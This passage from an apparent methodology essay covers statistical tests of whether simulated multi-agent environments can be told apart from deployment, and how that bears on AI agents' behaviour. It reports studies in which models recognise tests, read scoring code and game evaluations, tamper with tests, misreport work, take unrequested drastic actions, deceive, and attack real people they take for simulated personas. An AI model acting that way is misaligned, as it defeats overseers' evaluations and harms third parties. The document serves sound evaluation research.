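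The lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on TV. The upper end bounds only the advantage of this discriminator with this prompt and this view, and a better discriminator might have an advantage of 0.60 on the same runs.

### Setting an equivalence margin

Builders often want to claim that a discriminator cannot tell their simulation from deployment. A statistical test that finds no significant difference does not establish this, because a small experiment will often miss even a large difference.

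Suppose the builders had only 20 runs of each kind, and the discriminator labeled 12 of the simulated runs and 8 of the real runs as simulated. The advantage is 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.50. The difference is not significant because the interval includes 0, but an advantage of 0.50 fits the data about as well as one of −0.10. If a nonsignificant result counted as success, builders could pass by collecting fewer runs.

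An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the builders. Before seeing any verdicts, they choose a margin, the largest advantage they are prepared to ignore. They can claim equivalence only if the data rule out an advantage that large. For a one-sided 5% test, the measured advantage plus 1.645 standard errors must be below the margin.

With a margin of 0.10, the worked example fails because its upper limit is 0.28. If the discriminator labels about half of all runs as simulated, an experiment of that size will fail nearly 60% of the time even when the true advantage is 0. For example, a measured advantage of 0 would have an upper limit of about 0.12, which exceeds the margin.

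The number of runs needed in each set is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 310.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% test, and the 0.842 gives the experiment an 80% chance of success if the true advantage is 0. The two factors of 0.5 assume that the discriminator calls about half of all runs simulated, which is the least favourable case. The last number is the distance between the true advantage and the margin. Halving that distance quadruples the number of runs needed.

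| Margin | Runs per set if the true advantage is 0 | Runs per set if it is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 310 | 1,230 |
| 0.05 | 1,240 | 4,940 |

A nearly perfect simulation therefore needs far more runs to pass than a perfect one. Builders who expect a true advantage of 0.05 should plan for far more than 310 runs.

More simulated runs cannot make up for a shortage of real ones. With a margin of 0.10, the builders would need about 155 real runs even if they had unlimited simulated ones. The smaller reference set of Kissane and colleagues has only 25 real transcripts. With that many real transcripts and balanced verdicts, the upper limit on a measured advantage of 0 cannot fall below about 0.16, however many simulations the builders run.

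The test described so far checks only for a positive advantage. A discriminator with an advantage of −0.30 would pass it easily, even though it tells the two worlds apart but reverses the labels. To rule out advantages of both 0.10 and −0.10, the builders need two one-sided tests, which require about 430 runs in each set if the true advantage is 0.

The margin has to be chosen before the result is known, because almost any result passes some margin. After seeing an upper limit of 0.28, a builder could decide that 0.30 is good enough. A reasonable way to choose the margin is to measure how well the discriminator separates two sets of real runs. If it tells one real company from another with an advantage of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 may be stricter than a second real company could meet. The margin also depends on the purpose, and a test for sabotage presumably needs a smaller one than a training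 exercise.

A very large experiment can find a difference that is statistically significant but smaller than the margin, so the builders had already agreed to ignore it. With 5,000 runs in each set and an advantage of 0.04, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is above zero but below the margin.

Lim and Neo found an average gap of −1.2 percentage points between the win rates of continuations and their original sessions, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 1.5. That interval would fall within a margin of 5 points set in advance, but not within a margin of 3. It is narrow for ten sessions because each continuation is compared with its own original. If an unusual session scores poorly, its continuation probably will too, and the subtraction removes most of that shared effect.

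### Counting runs, not views

Each run of the four-agent company produces four views, so 100 runs give 400 verdicts. But those verdicts are not independent, because an odd request from the client may make all four traces from a run look simulated.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each run has m views, and the verdicts on any two views of one run have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

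1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With four views and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 400 views count as 160 independent ones. If the average advantage across the views were again 0.17 with the same two rates, treating all 400 as independent would give an interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The correct interval is wider, from about 0.06 to 0.28.

Reading all four views is still useful, because the builders would need about 195 runs in each set, instead of 310, to get the equivalent of 310 independent verdicts. But at a correlation of 0.5, no number of views from one run is worth more than two independent runs. Asking the same model for ten verdicts on one trace has a similar limit, because it averages out the model's inconsistency without adding new runs.

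The correlation can be much higher. Lim and Neo made nine continuations from each of ten real sessions, using three models and three scenarios. Differences between the sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. If the correlation within a session is about 0.92, the 90 continuations provide only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo calculated their interval from one value per session, so this correlation does not make it too narrow.

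The same problem arises when a judge compares many simulated traces with the same real ones. If one real session looks especially fake, it will lose to almost every simulation, and each loss will look like new evidence. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared 50 re-created coding sessions with 50 real ones, which gave 2,500 pairs. If a consistent judge saw no overall difference between two such sets, the standard error of the win rate would be about 5.8 percentage points. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would give only 1 point, although they would provide only as much information as about 74 independent pairs.

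They avoided most of this error by calculating a win rate for each re-created session and then an interval across those 50 rates. Because that interval treats the 50 real sessions as fixed, it shows how much the result might change with new re-creations, but not with a different set of real sessions. A conclusion about deployment in general needs to include both sources of uncertainty.

Resampling by run, a form of the bootstrap, does this without a formula for the correlation:

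1. Draw 100 runs at random from the 100 simulated ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the real runs.
3. Keep all the views from every run drawn, and calculate the advantage.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For paired comparisons, researchers draw the simulated and real runs separately in the same way, then keep every comparison between the runs drawn. To compare a group with a single judge, they should calculate both advantages from the same draw and subtract one from the other, since the group and the single judge judged the same runs.

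Researchers may need to resample units larger than a run. A dispute with a client can affect all five days of a working week, in which case they should resample whole weeks. If all the real days come from one company, resampling can't show how the result would vary across companies, so the report should limit its claim to that company.

### What to report with the number

An advantage of 0.17 means little without the conditions of the experiment.

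| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | Model and version, exact prompt, reasoning effort, tools, limit on tokens or time, and any part it played in building or tuning the simulation |
| Solo or group | Number of members, the view each one read, who could talk to whom, and the message budget |
| Traces | Length, the period they cover, and anything the researchers cut or converted |
| Reference set | Source, dates, selection rules, and the number of runs, people and companies |
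| Real-versus-real control | The same measure on two real sets, and how the researchers divided them |
| Planted fakes | The kinds and sizes of fault, and the share that the discriminator caught |
| Order | How the researchers balanced it, and how often a swap changed the answer |
| Date | When the discriminator gave its verdicts |

The result can depend heavily on the choice of discriminator. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judge the same audits, the two models differed greatly in how well they recognised them as audits. The report also has to include how much time and which tools the discriminator had, because a model that answers at once is in effect a different discriminator from the same model after an hour with analysis software.

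If researchers divide the real runs at random for the real-versus-real control, a discriminator that hasn't been trained on them will score the two halves alike on average, however strange its judgements are. Dividing the runs by month, team or company is more informative because it shows how far ordinary variation can change the verdicts. A random division is useful for a trained classifier, such as the one Eyjolfsdottir and Branson used on flies, because it can show whether the training and scoring procedure finds a difference where none exists.

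A reader should also know whether others can repeat the measurement. Ahlqvist and colleagues published their prompts and the 20 WildChat conversations in their reference set, but not the coding sessions, which the donors gave for internal use only. They also warn that developers may update or withdraw the models used in the study. Reporting the date and exact model version at least shows which model the figure describes. Builders who keep using a simulation should measure it again when a stronger model appears.

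Researchers should also report how many discriminators, prompts and subgroups they tried. If 20 discriminators guess at random, each on a separate sample of 100 simulated and 100 real runs, the best will show an advantage of about 0.13 on average. Lim and Neo checked nine combinations of model and scenario and found one in which the continuations scored noticeably below their sources, by 5.5 percentage points. They suspect that the judge may have treated that model differently because both came from DeepSeek. But with nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%, so the gap may also be noise.

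### A filled-in report

For a shared world, the report should give results for a single trace, the joint trace and a communicating group side by side, because the joint result doesn't show how distinguishable each trace is alone. For the simulated flies of Eyjolfsdottir and Branson, the discriminator's accuracy was 0.63 both on a pair of leg movements and on the two wings together. But it was 0.59 on each leg movement alone and close to chance on each wing alone.

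The following report for the four-agent company uses invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | One model, with its exact version and prompt in an appendix and written reasoning turned on. It played no part in building the simulation. |
| Single trace | The planning agent's trace, which gave the highest advantage on a separate set of runs |
| Joint trace | One judge reads all four traces, in random order |
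| Group | Four copies of the model read one trace each and may send six messages of up to 100 words apiece. The majority wins, and a tie counts as "simulated". |
| Compute | The same total limit in all three conditions |
| Traces | One working day, with all logs merged by the same program |
| Reference set | 100 working days at one company, from March to July 2026 |
| Margin | An advantage of 0.10, fixed before the first verdict |
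| Date of verdicts | September 2026 |

| Result | Single trace | Joint trace | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs called simulated | 62 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Real runs called simulated | 45 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Advantage | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 95% interval | 0.03 to 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.47 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Control: last 50 real days minus first 50 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
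| Altered real days called simulated | 18 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The altered days are real days in which the researchers changed a ticket's owner in one agent's trace so that it contradicted the other agents' traces.

The simulation does not meet the margin, because with the joint trace even the lower end of the interval is well above 0.10. The controls are all close to 0, but each is estimated from two sets of 50 days and could be off by about 0.20. They would therefore reveal only a large change at the company between March and July.

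The joint-trace judge has twice the advantage of the single-trace judge, which suggests that the simulation contains contradictions between views. The joint-trace judge can find such contradictions, since it called 78% of altered real days simulated and 44% of unaltered ones. The single-trace judge called 45% of each kind simulated, as it should if each altered trace looks ordinary by itself.

The group gain is 0.07. If the correlation between the group's verdicts and the single judge's is about 0.6, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to 0.19, so the discussion may or may not have helped. The group also called 55% of the altered days simulated, barely more than the 51% for unaltered days, so it apparently failed to combine what its members had seen. The builders should not take the group's lower advantage as a sign that agents would struggle to expose the simulation. They should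 first look at the contradictions that the joint-trace judge cited, then test the group again with a more structured exchange.

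## What the number says about behaviour in deployment

Suppose the builders of the four-agent company improve their simulation until even the joint-trace judge's advantage falls within the margin. They then give the agents a chance to sabotage a client's project, and no agent takes it. To conclude that the same agents would behave as well in the real company, the builders need four premises:

1. The discriminators are at least as good at recognising a simulation as the agents under test.
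2. The discriminators see everything those agents see, including what the agents could piece together from one another's views.
3. The reference set resembles the deployment that the builders care about.
4. Agents that cannot tell the simulation from deployment behave alike in both.

### How well the premises hold

A discriminator can be worse than the tested agents at recognising a simulation. In simulated cybersecurity exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in less than 10%. The models weren't asked whether the results were real, and the others might have recognised more of the simulations if they had been. Even so, a team that used one of those models as its only discriminator could have approved a simulation that Astra usually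 recognised. The discriminators should therefore include the tested model and, if there is one, a stronger model.

Even counting how often an agent suspects it is in a simulation can be difficult. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that their automated tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation when scanning whole transcripts, because Astra reasoned so differently from earlier models. They developed better measures, including checking each message separately.

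Agents that can explore may also find evidence that ordinary traces do not contain. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, recreated a simplified version of the test conditions. Some agents in this version read the test environment's source code, including the part that scored them, and changed their behaviour to suit what they thought the test rewarded. A discriminator given only runs in which no agent read the code would have had no evidence of this.

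One model in the reproduction, GLM 5.3, occasionally posted warnings to other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. The researchers had scripted those other agents, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning would change anyone's behaviour. In the four-agent company, however, the most observant agent could share its conclusion with the other three in a single message to the chat channel. A low average score across single traces would then be poor evidence about what the agents know.

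The premise about the reference set is hard to satisfy because opportunities for serious misconduct are rare. If they arise on 1% of real working days, a simulation that faithfully reproduced only the other 99% would have a TV of about 0.01. It would fall within almost any margin but would never test for serious misconduct. A simulation with such an opportunity in every run would have a TV of at least 0.99 if the opportunity was recognisable from the trace, however realistic its office was. The builders should therefore compare simulated opportunities with real ones, but they may have no logs of real ones.

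If even the best possible discriminator can barely tell the two worlds apart, agents must behave similarly in both. Their actions are part of the traces it compares, so the rate of any kind of action can differ between the worlds by at most TV. This guarantee is weak for rare behaviour. If agents sabotage one simulated run in 1,000 and TV is 0.05, the rate in deployment could be as high as 5.1%, which is 51 times the simulated rate. It could be higher still if TV is underestimated, and the builders have only a lower bound on it.

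Agents can also behave differently in two worlds without suspecting that either is a simulation. In the Astra exercises, the instructions listed the computers that the model was allowed to attack. On the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack outsiders, it carried out the most severe kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", such attacks fell to 4 of 49 runs. A discriminator would have little reason to read that sentence as a sign of either simulation or deployment. If real instructions usually included it and simulated ones did not, the discriminator could score near chance while the simulation greatly overstated the rate of attacks.

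### Whether conduct changes with realism

A high score does not show that agents behave differently in deployment either. Suppose suspicion of a test is the only thing that makes their conduct differ. Let a be the rate of misconduct among agents that suspect a test, and b the rate among those that do not. If suspicion has the same effect in both worlds, then

misconduct rate in simulation − misconduct rate in deployment = (suspicion rate in simulation − suspicion rate in deployment) × (a − b).

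The difference in suspicion rates is an advantage in which the agents' own suspicions serve as the verdicts. A discriminator can at best estimate this factor, and it gives no information about a − b, the effect of suspicion on behaviour.

How easily two settings can be told apart may be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour differs between them. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions that would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as putting a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for chemical reagents. Each model faced the same tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Any discriminator could tell the chat transcripts from the robot logs, though neither setting was deployment. The three private-weight models took the hazardous action about equally often in both settings, with a difference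 of −1 percentage point (95% interval −13 to 8). For the three open-weight models, the rate was 65 points higher with the robot arm.

Two experiments changed the realism of a test and measured the effect on misconduct. When Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor real codebases and prompts, the realism win rate rose about sevenfold, but they found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the software tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for such tampering, did it slightly more often, but the error bars were wide.

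The result for Sonnet 4.5 is weak evidence that realism makes no difference. There were only 50 audits of each kind, so if the model tampered in about half of them, a change of less than 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The judge still recognised about two thirds of the improved audits, so neither version may have been realistic enough to affect a model that changes its behaviour only when it is nearly certain it is deployed. Kissane and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

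Ahlqvist and colleagues measured misconduct with scores from two judge models. When critique refinement made the audits more realistic, these scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits were also milder, more gradual and longer, so they put the agents in different situations. The higher scores therefore don't establish that the first three models had been behaving well because they recognised the earlier audits as tests.

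Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the harm in an audit was explicit. It more often went along when the harm was part of routine work for someone who seemed to have the authority to ask, even when it had already identified the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 had more opportunities to misreport its work, because the refined audits contained long tasks with approval steps that it could skip. Both models also became more likely to give in to a sympathetic user who objected once.

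GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could not reach a human. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. It had also been the most willing of the four to obey blunt harmful requests, and the refined audits removed most of those requests. The new audits therefore changed the agents' conduct, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of realism from the effect of the new situations.

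Less realistic audits can reveal more misconduct than realistic ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with longer audits that used a similar amount of computing, tried several approaches and kept the one with the highest misconduct score. On all three models they tested, the longer audits found more misconduct, but their transcripts were less realistic. Choosing the worst of several attempts raises the score, so the score does not estimate how often the misconduct would occur in deployment.

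Other evidence comes from comparing agents that voiced suspicion with agents that did not. These comparisons show only correlation, because no researcher controlled which agents became suspicious. In the robot experiment, Alt found that each of the three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. If suspicion caused that whole difference, and agents suspected a test in 30% of simulated runs but only 10% of real ones, the simulation would understate the rate of unsafe actions by 3 percentage points.

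The setting may explain some of the difference, though. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those where the model acted step by step. DeepSeek was also far safer in chat than with the robot arm. If the 24% and 39% combine all the settings, as they appear to, suspicion would correlate with safety even if it had no effect on behaviour. Alt does not claim that suspicion systematically influences behaviour, and describes one episode in which it did not help. DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably called for carrying out the instruction, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

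In *Trilemma*, the simulated Slack workplace, agents that voiced suspicion did not behave better than those that didn't. Of the 41 agents acting for Alice or Carol that suspected an evaluation, 83% deceived someone, 34% with false claims and 49% with true but misleading statements, while 15% did neither. Of the ten that noticed only the simulation, 70% deceived someone, 20% with false claims and 50% with true but misleading statements. Subtracting both groups from the study's totals gives a rate of roughly three quarters for the agents that voiced neither suspicion. With groups this small, the differences could be chance. Most of the suspicious agents in the whole experiment also ran on two DeepSeek models, so comparing suspicious with unsuspicious agents partly means comparing models.

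In the 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. But the later models also suspected far more often that the exercise was testing whether they would behave well, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The later models may be better behaved or, more worryingly, better at recognising this kind of test. The models' training presumably differed in many other ways, so we can't tell which from this correlation.

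The same advantage could occur in a test that overstates misconduct or in one that understates it, because the direction of the error also depends on what the agent suspects. An agent that thinks its targets are simulated may be more reckless than it would be in deployment, while one that thinks someone is testing its ethics may be more careful.

### Real surroundings taken for a test

Agents can also mistake real surroundings for a test. *AI Safety* (2026) summarises three incidents in which Anthropic's models had been told they were in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. In the UK institute's incident in July 2026, the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and called the real people it was targeting "personas".

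The agents in these incidents were taking a test, but they mistakenly treated people and systems outside it as part of it. The same mistake can happen outside tests, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* cites an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal deployment traffic.

More realistic surroundings may not correct such a belief. When the institute's team later asked Mythos 5 whether the person was real, it cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant in about 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. In some answers, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a false clock, though it had been in use since June 2026. In a few, it took the agreement of independent websites about dates as a sign of a very good simulation. Even a perfectly consistent world will not convince an agent that counts consistency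 as evidence of simulation.

If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The team tested this by editing Mythos 5's summary of its work from just before it submitted the harmful code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and uninvolved. When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

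This was an experiment, unlike the comparisons between suspicious and unsuspicious agents, because the researchers controlled the evidence. Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence, but its conduct hardly did. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. For three of the six models, though, the gap between answers and conduct nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the person was real. The resumed runs were simulated, so the models may have acted partly on a suspicion they did not mention when asked. Even so, these results suggest that a model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to what it does during a task, and a discriminator's verdict is such an answer.

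If agents doubt that deployment is real as often as they doubt that the simulation is, their advantage is 0. This can happen when a workplace is so odd that everyone calls its real logs fake. The simulation then represents deployment fairly well in this respect, because the same share of agents in both believe they are in a simulation. But the agents are not necessarily safe, since those in deployment that believe nobody can be hurt may do real harm.

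The institute's team recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation, because saying so is not strong evidence that it is. The chance that the agent is right also depends on how common simulations are. Suppose a model says its surroundings are simulated in 24% of simulated runs, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol said this of its tool results, and in 0.76% of real runs. The remark is then about 30 times as likely in a simulation, but if only one run in 100 is a simulation, about three quarters of such remarks still come from real runs. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different kinds of work and may count different remarks. False alarms are probably much more common than 0.76% in real work that resembles a hacking exercise.

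An agent that behaved equally well whatever it believed about its surroundings would avoid the problem, because a − b would be 0. Astra often said that it should treat its surroundings as real despite its doubts, but Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes still attacked afterwards. It sometimes described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It also reported faults that did not exist, for instance when it miscounted the characters in a code and called the code fake. The researchers suggest that its talk of simulation may have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. If so, a more realistic simulation might remove the excuse without changing how Astra behaves.

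### Right conduct, wrong outcome

A simulation can predict an agent's actions correctly and still be wrong about their consequences. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated simulated smart-home tasks on real devices. In the simplest task, an agent switches a light on or off, and a check soon afterwards determines whether it worked. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, a camera showed that in 42 of them the light was still in the wrong state at the time of the check.

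All 240 lights reached the right state eventually, so the simulator was wrong only about the timing. This hardly matters for a lamp, but an agent that switches off a heater and immediately reports the room safe could be wrong for the same reason.

An agent often could not have seen the difference. At the time of the check, the home's software reported a state other than the one commanded in only 20 trials. So in at least 22 others, it reported that the light had changed while the camera showed that it had not. A discriminator reading the agent's trace would have found the expected command and the expected reply in both worlds. TV between traces limits how much the agent's recorded actions can differ, but not how much events outside the trace can differ.

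Adding a second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with stored results from 160 of the physical trials, and the two never disagreed when both gave a verdict. The second gave no verdict in the 40 trials with the shortest delay, because its clock moves in steps of a tenth of a second. Requiring both to agree lowered the failure rate among passed trials from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it left out those 40 trials. Both simulators missed the same failures, much as copies of one model may make the same errors when they judge a trace.

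Measurements from earlier physical trials helped Zhan and colleagues estimate which passes would fail on a door sensor that switches on a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured on real devices. In all eleven sessions, these estimates were better than a simpler forecast that ignored what was being checked. But in seven of the eight sessions in the second group, a table of each device's past delays did better than the estimates. These results all come from one home. At two other sites, the software never reported a false success, but the cameras were too slow to check the light itself over such short delays.

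How realistic a simulation seems to a discriminator and how accurately it predicts outcomes are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own measurement. The builders of the four-agent company could give the same agents ordinary work in simulation and in deployment, then compare how often clients miss a rescheduled call, invoices go out with the wrong amount or two people do the same job. They should take these outcomes from the clients and the accounts, because an agent's trace may show only that it sent the message. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked whether a chatbot's failure rates with simulated users predicted its failure rates with real users. Ordinary failures are common enough to count, but a simulation that predicts missed calls accurately may still be wrong about sabotage.
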